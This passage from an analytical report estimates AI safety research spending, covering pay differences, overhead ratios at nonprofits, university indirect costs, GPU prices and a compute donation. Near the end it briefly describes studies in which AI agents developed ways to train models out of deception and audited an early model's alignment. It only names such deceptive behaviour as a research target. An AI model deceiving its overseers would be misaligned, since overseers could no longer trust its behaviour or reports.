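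The harder choice is whose pay to divide by. Bloom and colleagues used a single wage for each period, and note in slides on the paper that this weights researchers by their wages. Someone who earns twice the standard wage counts as two effective researchers. Dividing $10 million of AI safety spending by a single wage of $200,000 gives 50 effective researchers whether a nonprofit or Anthropic spends it, which leaves the difference in pay uncorrected. Dividing by each employer's own pay gives 50 at the nonprofit and 7.7 at Anthropic.

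Using each employer's own pay assumes that all researchers of the stated kind are equally useful wherever they work, while using a single wage assumes that someone who earns 6.5 times as much does 6.5 times as much research.

### A researcher who changes jobs

Suppose a nonprofit researcher on $200,000 moves to a company, on Anthropic's average of $1.29 million, and carries on with the same project. (In practice the project might change, because the company has more compute and better access to models.)

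| $ million a year | Before | After, old post left empty | After, old post refilled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nonprofit | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Company | 0 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| Total | 0.20 | 1.29 | 1.49 |
| Researchers | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If nobody fills the person's old post at the nonprofit, measured safety spending rises more than sixfold, while a total that covers only nonprofit spending falls to zero. If the company then starts recording its RSUs, the same person's cost climbs to about $3.6 million, or 18 times the original salary. This second increase comes a year or two after the person changed jobs, which was the only real change.

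A few such moves are enough to distort a field's spending trend. Suppose 100 nonprofit researchers cost $200,000 each, or $20 million in total. If 20 of them move to jobs where they cost $1.29 million each, the total becomes $16 million + $25.8 million = $41.8 million. Spending has more than doubled, and an estimator who still divides by last year's $200,000 would report 209 researchers when there are 100. Estimators have to update the pay figure whenever the mix of employers changes, and for a time series they need a record of how many researchers worked at each type of employer.

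### When extra money raises pay

Extra funding can also raise pay by itself. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, argued that a lot of government research money has this effect. Most R&D spending is salaries, and training a scientist takes years, so when the government spends more, employers bid for much the same people and wages go up. He found this pattern in US wage data, particularly for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work was tied to defence. He concluded that conventional estimates of how well R&D policy works might be 30–50% too high.

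The size of the effect depends on how many more people enter the field when pay rises. Suppose a field has 100 researchers paid $200,000 each, and funders raise its budget from $20 million to $30 million.

| Response to a 1% rise in pay | Researchers | Pay, $ |
|---|---:|---:|
| No new researchers | 100 | 300,000 |
| 0.5% more researchers | 114 | 262,000 |
| 1% more | 122 | 245,000 |
| 2% more | 131 | 229,000 |
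| Unlimited supply at the current pay | 150 | 200,000 |

In the middle row, the extra $10 million buys 22 more researchers, at about $450,000 each. That is more than anyone earns, because nearly half of the new money goes to raises for the 100 people already there. Dividing the $10 million by the old salary would give an estimate of 50 new researchers, and even dividing by the new salary would give 41.

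Employers who get none of the new money also have to pay the higher wages. *rerouting the pork barrel* quotes Goolsbee's example of computer manufacturers, who had to pay electrical engineers more because the government was hiring them for its own projects.

#### Whether safety hiring fits

There is good evidence of a bidding war for AI researchers in general. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO* that Meta offered some senior people packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and hired more than 20 of OpenAI's staff. OpenAI responded with one-off retention bonuses, some worth millions. These bonuses are a very clear case of Goolsbee's effect, because they raise spending without adding researchers.

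OpenAI's British subsidiary doubled its average number of staff from 55 to 110 in 2025, while its cost per person rose 109%, according to Xataka's *OpenAI ha tenido que hacer públicos sus salarios de Reino Unido*. Staff costs rose about 4.2-fold, from roughly £62 million to £258 million. At the previous year's cost per person, the 110 staff would have cost about £123 million, so higher pay accounts for the other £135 million, or 69% of the increase. But most of the pay is stock, whose recorded cost depends partly on OpenAI's valuation, and the new hires may have been more senior. The subsidiary's reported R&D spending rose much less, from £48.2 million to £117.8 million, or 22% per employee. The £117.8 million is less than half of that year's staff costs, so it presumably leaves out many of the share awards.

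It may be that none of these people are safety researchers, and there is little direct evidence on safety hiring. There is also reason to think that safety grants raise pay less than government R&D did in Goolsbee's study. The US government funded a large fraction of the country's R&D. Philanthropic funders committed about $513 million to AI safety in 2025, while Anthropic alone spent almost $4.9 billion on staff in the first nine months of 2026. A nonprofit hiring a good machine learning engineer is a small buyer in a big market, so its hiring won't change what such engineers are paid.

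Few people can lead a safety research team, and training more takes years. If funders triple their grants in a year, as Coefficient Giving expects to do, the number of team leaders can't triple as well. Some of the money will probably go on raises for them or sit unspent while posts stay open. Goolsbee's argument seems to fit team leaders well, but it fits junior posts less well because training programmes can bring in newcomers from software, mathematics and physics fairly quickly.

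Spending on capabilities research probably affects safety researchers' pay more than safety spending does. AI companies bid up salaries for people who could do either job, so a nonprofit has to pay the same researcher more or lose them. If a safety budget grows by 20% while pay grows by 30%, it pays for about 8% fewer people.

Funders could collect better evidence fairly easily by asking the organisations they support what they pay for the same job each year, how long posts stay open, and how many applicants they would have been happy to hire. If pay for the same job jumps after a large round of grants and posts still take a year to fill, the grants are mostly raising pay.

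### Whether higher pay buys better research

This correction treats high pay as a higher price for the same work, which could be quite wrong. A company that pays $1.29 million can choose from far more applicants than a nonprofit that pays $200,000. If it ends up with much better researchers, dividing its spending by its own pay hides a real difference in quality. For $10 million to buy as much safety research at Anthropic's rates as at the nonprofit's, each company researcher would have to be worth about 6.5 nonprofit researchers. That isn't impossible, because one researcher's idea can be worth more than the combined output of a large team.

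Pay may not reflect a person's value to safety research, because a company pays for what that person adds to its business. This may include training models more cheaply, shipping products faster or not working for a rival. Anthropic had $6.6 million in revenue per employee over the year to September 2026, according to thezvi, so it can afford to pay a lot for a small commercial advantage. Someone who is excellent at making large training runs stable might be worth $5 million a year to a company but be no better than average at working out whether a model is deceiving its overseers. A researcher with a deep understanding of deception in AI models may also have few skills that a product team would bid for.

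Some of the pay gap clearly has nothing to do with ability. OpenAI's valuation rose from $500 billion in October 2025 to $852 billion in March 2026, according to Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var*. If the share price rose in proportion, a grant of the same number of shares would have cost 70% more within six months, and the staff's research ability is unlikely to have improved that much. Location also affects pay. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, has said that one software engineer in Silicon Valley costs as much as three or four of the same level in Europe.

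Very high pay can also attract people for the wrong reasons. Anthropic's recruiters reportedly ask candidates how they would react if the company gave up its AI research for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. One candidate admitted he wouldn't be happy. The company presumably asks because it worries that some applicants come mainly for the money.

Pay is still some evidence of quality. Among researchers doing the same kind of work for the same employer in the same year, the better-paid ones are probably better on average. Between employers, the most reasonable approach is to attribute part of the pay gap ($1.09 million per person in the example) to quality and show how much the answer depends on the size of that part.

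| Share of the gap that reflects better safety research | One company researcher equals | $10 million at the company buys the equivalent of |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0% | 1.0 nonprofit researchers | 7.7 |
| 20% | 2.1 | 16 |
| 50% | 3.7 | 29 |
| 100% | 6.5 | 50 |

A share near the bottom of this range seems most plausible, because much of the pay is stock and many other things affect it. Looking at people who had offers from both a nonprofit and a company could narrow the range. If a nonprofit that normally pays $200,000 offered someone $300,000, it presumably thought that person's safety work was worth about 1.5 times the usual amount. Most of a company's $1.29 million offer to the same person would then be for something other than safety work. Nonprofits often avoid large differences in pay between colleagues, so their offers will understate how much they value the best candidates, but those offers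 are at least for safety work.

### Pay that researchers give up

Low nonprofit salaries distort the figures in the opposite direction. A researcher who turns down $1.29 million a year to work for $200,000 is in effect contributing $1.09 million a year to safety research, but spending totals don't include that amount.

Suppose a nonprofit spends $10 million on 50 researchers, and 20 of them could have had jobs at Anthropic's average pay. Those 20 together give up $21.8 million a year, more than twice the recorded budget. If only five could have had such jobs, the figure is $5.5 million. Counting all 50 would overstate the figure, because many good safety researchers have never had an offer from a frontier company and some wouldn't get one.

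The amount also depends on how the stock is valued. A researcher who turned down the 10,000 options in the earlier example gave up $20,000 at their accounting value and $942,600 with hindsight. For someone deciding between two jobs, the right figure is what the options seemed to be worth at the time, which will usually be closer to the accounting value. Some people would turn down the company anyway, because they prefer the independence of a nonprofit or don't want to help a frontier company. They still do the work for much less than they could earn, but calling the whole difference a sacrifice would be odd.

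Forgone pay shouldn't be added to a count of effective researchers, because the count already includes those 50 people. But an estimate of what society gives up for safety research should include it, because a skilled person who works on safety isn't available to do anything else. By that measure, the nonprofit's research costs about $32 million a year if 20 researchers had the outside offers. Much of the research's apparent cheapness comes from researchers accepting less than they could earn elsewhere.

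Some company staff give money back more visibly, by pledging stock to charity. Anthropic has a special class of voting shares for employees, and as thezvi reads the prospectus, employees hold them almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged. If an employee sells some of that stock and gives $1 million to a safety nonprofit, that money should count as philanthropic spending when the nonprofit uses it. If the employee works on safety, their pay should still count in the company's total. This isn't double counting, because the donation pays for additional work by whoever the nonprofit hires.

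## Correcting for overhead and for what a grant or a salary covers

A grant to a nonprofit may have to cover payroll taxes, rent, an operations manager, cloud computing and a conference as well as the researchers' salaries. Estimates of safety spending inside companies often start from a headcount and a typical salary, which leave out the other costs.

Suppose a nonprofit and a company each employ ten safety researchers at $200,000 a year. The nonprofit's funders give it $4 million for the year, half of which goes to salaries. Someone estimates the company's spending by multiplying ten by $200,000 and gets $2 million. The nonprofit then seems to do twice as much research as the company, even though both have the same number of researchers on the same pay. The two figures add up to $6 million, which is neither the pay of all 20 researchers ($4 million) nor the cost of employing them and running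 their experiments (perhaps $8 million).

An estimator can fix this by counting only the part of the grants that covers pay, or by raising the company's figure to full cost. Both methods require the ratio of total cost to pay.

### From salary to fully loaded cost

McAleese estimated total spending by doubling salaries. He started by assuming that payroll taxes, health insurance and retirement benefits add about 30% to salaries, before office space, travel and compute. In the tax returns he used, total expenses were 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research.

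The 30% looks high for safety nonprofits. Redwood paid $99,955 in payroll taxes and benefits on wages of $742,219 in 2024, or about 13%, according to Siviq, a website that copies nonprofits' tax filings line by line. FAR.AI's share was also 13%, according to Siviq. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Form 990* (2025) implies about 15% for 2023. One reason is that the largest US payroll tax applied only to about the first $169,000 of salary in 2024, so the percentage falls as pay rises above that. FAR.AI also reported no pension contributions.

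The costs below are invented, but the taxes and benefits are in line with those filings.

| Cost of one nonprofit researcher | $ a year | Running total, $ | Multiple of salary |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Salary | 200,000 | 200,000 | 1.0 |
| Payroll taxes and benefits | 30,000 | 230,000 | 1.15 |
| Office | 25,000 | 255,000 | 1.3 |
| Support staff and administration | 45,000 | 300,000 | 1.5 |
| Compute | 60,000 | 360,000 | 1.8 |
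| Travel and events | 40,000 | 400,000 | 2.0 |

The fully loaded cost here is $300,000, or 1.5 times the salary, because compute and events are separate items.

The multiple used to convert pay into total cost should shrink as pay rises, because a desk costs the same at any salary. Anthropic's average staff cost of $1.29 million already includes payroll taxes and benefits. If office space and support cost another $140,000 per person, they would add 11%, so doubling the $1.29 million to cover them would greatly overstate the total.

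### The ratio at four nonprofits

The 2024 figures below come from the news organisation ProPublica's summaries of nonprofits' tax returns (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* and *Redwood Research Group Inc*) and from Siviq's copy of FAR.AI's return. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI agents.

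| Nonprofit, 2024 | Total expenses, $ million | Wages, $ million | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MIRI | 6.51 | 4.31 | 1.5 |
| METR | 8.23 | 4.08 | 2.0 |
| Redwood Research | 2.92 | 0.74 | 3.9 |
| FAR.AI | 8.60 | 2.01 | 4.3 |

Wages here are the sum of two lines on the return, one for officers and key employees and one for everyone else. Leaving out the officers' line would be a serious mistake at a small research organisation, where the officers may do much of the research. Without that line, Redwood's ratio would be 21.

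Grants to other organisations explain some of the spread. Redwood's expenses include $680,000 that it transferred to Constellation, a research centre that was formerly one of its own programmes. Of this, $430,000 was the value of improvements to a leased building rather than cash. FAR.AI passed on $1.46 million in research grants. Without these transfers, the ratios fall to 3.0 for Redwood and 3.6 for FAR.AI.

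Spending on compute also raises the ratios. Redwood paid $623,000 to two cloud companies and OpenAI for computing and model access, and removing that as well lowers its ratio to 2.2. Redwood recorded only $270,000 under information technology, so removing that line alone would leave in more than half of its compute spending. FAR.AI recorded $1.93 million under information technology. Without that, its ratio is 2.6, though the line probably includes some ordinary office software.

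Contractors raise the ratio because their fees count as expenses but not as wages. Redwood spent $337,000 on contractors, including $105,000 for research management. If all of them did work that employees might otherwise have done, their fees could be counted as wages, which would lower Redwood's ratio from 2.2 to 1.5.

Most of the remaining difference at FAR.AI comes from what the organisation does. It runs events and a shared office in Berkeley for 40 to 50 people from the wider field, and its own research programme accounted for $2.96 million, or 34%, of its $8.6 million in expenses. Counting all of its expenses as research would nearly triple the research figure.

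A high ratio therefore doesn't indicate high overhead. Redwood classed only 9% of its expenses as management and general costs, and FAR.AI 13%. MIRI's ratio is low, as one would expect of an organisation that does much of its work by thinking and writing.

For the four nonprofits together, expenses were 2.4 times wages, or 2.2 times excluding Redwood's and FAR.AI's transfers. McAleese's rule of 2 still works fairly well for a group of nonprofits, but it would be wrong by a factor of two for FAR.AI. The ratios also change from year to year. Redwood's was 2.5 in 2022, when it had a much larger staff, and its 2026 grant of more than $70 million will probably change it again.

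Dividing a grant by the ratio of total spending to wages gives the amount that reaches all staff, including people who don't do research. The researchers' share is therefore smaller, even when the ratio is correct. At FAR.AI, 23% of wages went on management and general work.

### How universities charge overhead

A US university calculates its indirect cost rate by adding up what it spends on buildings, utilities, libraries and administration, estimating how much of that supports research, and dividing that amount by its direct research costs. Federal officials review the calculation and negotiate a rate that usually applies to the university's federal grants for several years. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) stresses that these rates are specific to each institution. The administrative part can't exceed 26 percentage points, so at least 34 points of a 60% rate must be for facilities.

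The rate is a percentage of direct costs, not of the whole grant. In an example from Statecraft, an interview series about government, a researcher asks for $1 million in direct costs and the university might get another $500,000 for laboratory space and shared equipment. That is a rate of 50%, but overhead takes only a third of the $1.5 million. At a 60% rate, every $100 of direct costs brings $60 of overhead, and 60/160 is 37.5%. In general:

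**overhead's share of the total = rate / (1 + rate)**

| Rate | Overhead's share of the total | Direct costs in a $1 million total |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10% | 9.1% | $909,000 |
| 15% | 13.0% | $870,000 |
| 50% | 33.3% | $667,000 |
| 60% | 37.5% | $625,000 |

These shares are upper limits for federal grants, because the rate applies only to a portion of direct costs called modified total direct costs. This base excludes tuition, expensive equipment and most of the money the university passes to other institutions. If a project has $1 million in direct costs and $250,000 of that falls outside the base, a 60% rate adds $450,000 in overhead, which is 31% of the $1.45 million total.

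#### What a PhD student costs a grant

Tuition matters a great deal for PhD students. A grant that supports a student often pays the university's tuition charge as well as the stipend. Suppose that a student receives a stipend of $45,000, and that health insurance costs $5,000 and tuition $30,000. (Real tuition charges vary widely, and some universities waive part of them.)

| Terms | Cost to the grant, $ | Students per $10 million |
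|---|---:|---:|
| Stipend only | 45,000 | 222 |
| Tuition waived, 10% overhead | 55,000 | 182 |
| Tuition charged, 10% overhead | 88,000 | 114 |
| Tuition charged, 60% overhead | 110,000 | 91 |

The last row applies the 60% overhead rate to the stipend and insurance but not to tuition. The student costs the grant almost two and a half times the stipend, but is paid only the stipend. Some of the tuition may also go toward the university's general budget, since a fourth-year PhD student usually takes few classes.

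### Attempts to cap the rate at 15%

The Trump administration has tried to cap indirect cost rates at 15% at several federal agencies. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, announced such a cap in February 2025 for current and new grants. On 5 January 2026 a federal appeals court unanimously upheld a ruling against the NIH cap, as Facilities Dive reported.

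The court held the NIH cap unlawful for two reasons, according to Venable's *First Circuit Holds NIH Rate Caps Unlawful* (2026). Congress has prohibited the cap in the health department's spending laws since 2018, and the cap conflicted with the Uniform Guidance, the government's general rules for grants. NIH pays for little AI safety research, so the caps at other agencies matter more here. A court in Massachusetts held the Defense Department's cap unlawful too. By October 2026 the department was appealing an award of legal fees in that case, according to Setty's *DOD Seeks 1st Circ. Relief Over Fee Award In Grant Cap Case* (2026). Universities have also fought a cap at the National Science Foundation, according to Ayele's *Yale Challenges NSF's Indirect Cost Cap* (2026).

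Universities may still face new rules. In May 2026 the White House's Office of Management and Budget proposed sweeping changes to the Uniform Guidance, including to which costs a grant may cover. Harvard objected that the changes would politicise funding and hold back science (Sweet, *University opposes changes to federal-grant guidelines*, 2026). A spending law signed in September stops the office from finalising them through 11 December 2026 (Legal 500, *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance*, 2026). The office is still pursuing them, though, and scheduled consultation sessions for November (Legal 500, *Tribes*, 2026). The NIH ruling rests partly on the Uniform Guidance, so rewriting the guidance could remove one of the court's two reasons. The other reason, the language in the health department's spending laws, would remain, but that language protects NIH grants, not every agency's.

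For now, an estimator should use each university's negotiated rate for federal grants. If a 15% cap replaced a 60% rate, $10 million of federal grants would cover $8.7 million of direct costs instead of $6.25 million, or 39% more, but the university would still have to pay overhead costs such as heating.

### Overhead policies of private funders

Coefficient Giving's rules affect more of the field's grants than any other funder's. Its *Policy on Indirect Costs* limits universities' overhead to 10% of total direct costs, so a $110 grant can include at most $10 of overhead. Universities also can't charge overhead on money they pass to a subgrantee or subcontractor. The funder's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* calls the 10% limit non-negotiable and gives 15% as the typical limit for other organisations. The FTX Future Fund intended to copy the university limit before it collapsed.

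Funders outside AI safety set a range of limits on overhead. A list from Carnegie Mellon University gives 10% for the Gates Foundation's grants to US universities, 20% for the Ford Foundation and zero for the Grable Foundation. Two funders with the same percentage may also apply it to different bases. GiveWell's *Policy on Indirect Costs* (2023), from a charity evaluator that mostly funds global health, allows 10% but includes the first $25,000 of each subgrant in the base. If a university project has $100,000 in direct costs and passes $40,000 of that to a partner, the university could charge GiveWell $8,500 in overhead but Coefficient only $6,000.

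Nonprofits can meet their 15% limit on indirect costs even when their expenses are two to four times their wages, because Coefficient defines indirect costs as general running costs that an organisation doesn't allocate to a specific project. Compute for a project is a direct cost, and so is rent if the organisation can assign it to the project. In the $400,000 example, the rate is 13% if only the $45,000 for support and administration is indirect, but 21%, which is over the limit, if the $25,000 office is indirect too. The nonprofit spends the same amount either way, so readers can't infer much about its efficiency from a reported overhead rate unless they know how it classified its costs.

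### Following $1 million to the researchers

The table shows how much of $1 million ends up as pay for people doing research through each of four routes. All the inputs are assumptions except Coefficient's 10% limit.

- **University grant.** PhD students cost what they did in the earlier example. Postdocs earn $75,000, and their benefits cost another 25%.
- **Nonprofit grant.** Each researcher earns $200,000 and costs $400,000 in total, including compute and events.
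- **Grants to individuals.** Eight independent researchers receive $125,000 each. From this, each of them pays $12,000 for a desk, $8,000 for health insurance, $7,000 for the payroll tax that an employer would have paid, and $8,000 for equipment, software and travel.
- **Company payroll.** Each researcher earns $1.2 million in cash and stock. Taxes, benefits, office space and support add $200,000.

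| Route for $1 million | Reaches research labour, $ | Researcher-years |
|---|---:|---:|
| University, PhD students, 10% overhead | 511,000 | 11.4 |
| University, PhD students, 60% overhead | 409,000 | 9.1 |
| University, postdocs, 10% overhead | 727,000 | 9.7 |
| University, postdocs, 60% overhead | 500,000 | 6.7 |
| Nonprofit | 500,000 | 2.5 |
| Individuals | 720,000 | 8.0 |
| Company, full cost of employment | 857,000 | 0.7 |

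The company passes the largest share of its money to researchers but employs the fewest of them, mainly because its pay is so high. Its share also looks higher in the table because its $1 million excludes compute, while the nonprofit's includes it. Without compute and events, the nonprofit's share would rise from 50% to 67%. The nonprofit figures also depend on which organisation is used. At MIRI's 2024 ratio, $662,000 of the $1 million would reach staff of all kinds, compared with only $233,000 at FAR.AI's.

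If an estimator had calculated the company's $1 million by adding up pay, all of it would reach researchers, because that method counts only pay. Recording the individual grants at face value is similarly misleading, because the whole $1 million arrives in researchers' bank accounts, but they then spend $280,000 of it on things an employer would have bought.

Under these assumptions, $10 million of nonprofit grants represents less spending than $10 million of company pay. The nonprofits spend $5 million on research pay, while the company spends $10 million. On the full cost of employment, excluding compute and events, the nonprofits spend $7.5 million and the company spends $11.7 million.

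### What overhead pays for

Overhead pays for space, equipment, accounting and legal help, which a researcher with a low-overhead grant has to find elsewhere or do without. So the table alone isn't a case for funding whoever passes on the largest share. The eight individuals could raise their pay by $96,000 in total by giving up their desks and working at home, but they might learn less from one another. If each also spent a tenth of the year on invoices and other administration, the grants would buy 7.2 researcher-years instead of 8.

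Sometimes another organisation pays part of a grantee's overhead. FAR.AI spent $1.14 million on its shared office and the programmes there in 2024, or about $23,000–29,000 per member. A small grantee with a subsidised desk there looks cheap because part of its cost appears in FAR.AI's accounts. Someone has to pay for overhead, since a nonprofit whose funders all refuse to cover accounting will eventually have trouble with its accounts. The MacArthur Foundation accepts in its *Indirect Cost Policy* that such costs are necessary, and it based the policy on a study of more than 130,000 nonprofits that looked at the rates of financially healthy ones.

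Some overhead charges may not be justified. *How to Make Federal Grant Money Go Further* (Chicago Booth Review, 2026) describes research by Anthony Le and co-authors on accounting standards that the US introduced for universities in 1996. The standards required universities to separate direct from indirect costs consistently and limited which expenses they could claim. Research costs then fell, with no observable change in the number of publications or patents. Le thinks this was mainly because better information helped NIH turn down applicants likely to spend money on things other than research. If he is right, some of the earlier spending bought little research. But the finding supports clearer accounts more than a flat cap, which cuts useful and wasteful overhead alike. Counts of papers and patents could also miss a decline in quality.

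### Costs that universities absorb

When a funder pays less than the full overhead, the university has to make up the difference. *Indirect Costs*, a page from Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, explains that the Faculty then diverts money from its other priorities. A funder that caps overhead at 10% relies on tuition fees, endowments, public money or other funders to pay the rest.

Universities also pay most of their professors' salaries. In the US, a professor often has a nine-month contract for teaching and research, and a research grant may add only a month or two of summer pay. Suppose a professor earns $180,000 over nine months and spends 40% of that time on an AI safety project. The project's grant pays for one summer month and two PhD students, with 10% overhead, while the university's negotiated overhead rate is 60%.

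| One year of the project, $ | Grant pays | University pays |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two PhD students, including tuition | 160,000 | 0 |
| Professor, summer month | 20,000 | 0 |
| Professor, 40% of nine months | 0 | 72,000 |
| Overhead | 18,000 | 54,000 |
| Total | 198,000 | 126,000 |

The research costs $324,000, of which the grant covers 61%. If the students work on the project full time, the team supplies about 2.4 FTEs. Spending per FTE is then $83,000 if the estimator counts only the grant, and $136,000 if the estimator includes the university's contribution. For simplicity, the example leaves out the professor's benefits and the overhead on the professor's time, both of which would increase the university's share.

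The $54,000 estimate of unpaid overhead may be too high. A negotiated rate is an average across the university, including chemistry and biology laboratories that cost far more to run than offices where people work on laptops. If the project's true overhead rate were 30%, the university would absorb $18,000 instead, and the grant would cover 69% of a total cost of $288,000.

Whether to include the university's money depends on the purpose of the estimate. A total of what philanthropic funders spent should include only the $198,000. An estimate of what the research cost should include the full amount, marked as partly imputed, because the university may not record how much of the professor's time went to AI safety. A funder shouldn't assume it can buy unlimited research at $83,000 per FTE, because doubling the grant might pay for two more students but wouldn't make the university hire a second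 professor to supervise them.

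## Correcting for compute and for research done by AI systems

So far, this report has listed compute as a single dollar amount alongside the cost of researchers. But the same dollar amount can represent very different amounts of computing, and some compute spending now pays for AI systems that do research themselves.

### What an hour of computing costs

Most AI research runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), which cloud companies rent out by the hour. On 1 October 2026 one of these companies, Nebius, raised its hourly list price for the H100, a widely used Nvidia GPU, from $3.85 to $4.50, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Customers who commit for longer usually pay less. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* put one-year H100 contracts at $2.35 an hour in March 2026. Sarı (2026) found in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* that the largest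 cloud companies list the same GPU at three to six times the price of the cheapest specialist providers.

A company that owns its chips also has an internal cost. Suppose a GPU costs $30,000 and runs for 80% of the time over five years, or about 35,000 hours. The chip then costs $0.86 an hour, and electricity, buildings and staff add $0.50, for a total of $1.36. A million GPU-hours of safety research would cost $1.4 million internally, $2.4 million on a one-year contract or $4.5 million at Nebius's list price. If the company is short of chips and could have rented those hours out at $3 each, it also gave up $3 million in revenue.

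SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* includes a Chinese university's reported price of 1.2 yuan an hour for a GPU, about 38% below the 1.92 yuan a commercial platform charged for the same GPU. SMM warns against comparing the two directly, because subsidies may be lowering the university's price.

The price of a GPU-hour also depends on the date. World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* reports that H100 rental prices rose from just under $2 an hour at the start of 2026 to nearly $3 by August, so customers on older fixed-price contracts were paying less than the market rate. News reports differ on the size of the increase, even when they use the same data provider. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives a 35% rise for the H100 and 160% for the newer H200, while *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 54% and 143%.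 An estimator who converts GPU-hours into dollars should publish the hours, the price and the date.

### Nvidia's $50 million a year

Donated computing is harder to value because the donor's estimate is usually the only one. In October 2026 NVIDIA announced a compute donation "valued at $250 million" for UK research on the safety and security of AI agents. The company will provide $50 million of computing a year for five years through cloud companies in the UK. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* correctly described the pledge as computing resources. The Tribune's *NVIDIA to invest USD 250 million in UK AI safety research* called it an investment and referred to "funding", though it also mentioned the computing resources.

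The $50 million donation of compute doesn't pay for any researchers, although treating it as cash and dividing by $400,000, the full cost of a nonprofit researcher in the earlier example, would give 125 researchers a year. The donation can free up cash, but only as much as the recipient would otherwise have spent on compute. A laboratory that had budgeted $300,000 for compute and then receives $1 million worth can hire one more person and run experiments it wouldn't otherwise have paid for.

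Nvidia's announcement gives no price per GPU-hour. If Nvidia valued the $50 million donation at Nebius's H100 list price, it amounts to 11.1 million GPU-hours, enough to run about 1,270 GPUs nonstop for a year. The same hours can be bought for much less.

| Price basis | $ per H100-hour | Value of one year, $ million |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nebius list price, October 2026 | 4.50 | 50 |
| Market rent, August 2026 | 3.00 | 33 |
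| Spot price, 46.2% below list | 2.42 | 27 |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | 2.35 | 26 |

The spot row uses the average discount that AIMultiple calculated for modern GPUs in November 2026. Spot customers pay less because the provider can interrupt their work, and the discount doesn't account for the cost of restarting it.

The $50 million could also be what Nvidia expects to pay the cloud companies, though it has not yet agreed commercial terms with them. At $2.35 an hour, $50 million would buy 21.3 million GPU-hours, which would cost $96 million at list price.

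The choice of valuation noticeably changes a field total. To show by how much, the table adds the donation to the $513 million that philanthropic funders committed in 2025.

| How the donation enters the total | Added, $ million | Total, $ million |
|---|---:|---:|
| Whole pledge, treated as cash in the year of the announcement | 250 | 763 |
| One year at the donor's value | 50 | 563 |
| One year at the spot price | 27 | 540 |

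The first row raises the total by 49% and the last by 5%. Even 5% may be too high for safety research alone, because part of the donation will go to two laboratories whose work could make AI more capable. One, led by Oxford, works on helping AI systems learn and adapt. The other, led by University College London, explores new AI architectures.

Changes in GPU rental prices will also affect how much research the pledge supports. At Nebius's September price for the H100, $50 million would have bought 13 million hours, and the October increase alone cut that number by 14%. But GPUs usually get cheaper as they age, so the pledge may buy far more computing in its fifth year than in its first.

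### Why equal budgets employ different numbers of people

A theory group may need little more than laptops. An interpretability team has to run the models it studies, often thousands of times, and a team that tests new training methods has to train models as well as run them. Suppose each group has $4 million a year and each researcher costs $300,000 before compute. The compute figures are invented.

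| Group | Compute per researcher, $ | Researchers | Researchers if compute prices rise by half |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Theory | 10,000 | 12.9 | 12.7 |
| Interpretability | 200,000 | 8.0 | 6.7 |
| Training experiments on large models | 1,700,000 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

The interpretability figure isn't far from Redwood Research's compute spending in 2024, which was 84 cents for every dollar of wages.

Compute needs can differ just as much within one kind of research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop ways to train small models out of bad behaviour such as deception. Each method got about half an hour of training on one H200, and that half hour costs $2.70 at Nebius's October price. Training with all 1,601 methods would cost about $4,300, excluding the cost of scoring the results. Training cost rises roughly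 in proportion to model size, so the same training on a model with 72 billion parameters instead of 2 billion would cost nearly $100 per method.

Dividing a field's budget by a single average cost per researcher, compute included, undercounts researchers in a field that is mostly theory and overcounts them in one that is mostly large experiments. Having fewer researchers for the same budget doesn't mean a compute-heavy group is wasteful, because some questions can only be answered by training a large model.

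### Access to unreleased models

Some experiments depend on access that outside researchers can't buy. Chen and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, also had agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't had most of its alignment training. The agents tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set brought the model's score on an automated safety audit to 65%, close to the released version's 72%. An outside group with the same budget could have bought the agents and the GPUs but not access to the early model.

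Such access lets researchers see problems that later training might hide, and test a fix on the kind of model that will be released. It can also show that a promising method doesn't work. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried one of their best methods from small models on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training systems. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.

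Outside researchers may be unable to fully study even a released model. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) couldn't properly test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, as a researcher because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research.

Access to an unreleased model has no list price, unlike credits for a public one, and inventing a dollar value for it would make a spending total less reliable. An estimator can instead list which models each group could use, how early it got them, and whether its researchers could retrain them or see their internal workings.

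### What an hour of AI research costs

In April 2026 Wen and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic, reported using AI agents as alignment researchers. The problem was how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one, much as people may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. They measured success by the share of a performance gap that a method recovered:

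**gap recovered = (method's score − weak model's score) / (best score − weak model's score)**

The best score is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. If the weak model scores 60% and the best score is 80%, a method that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a test about which chatbot answers people prefer. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, proposing methods, running experiments and sharing their findings on a forum. After a combined 800 hours, they had recovered 97%. This cost about $18,000, which Anthropic says went to tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) and model training.

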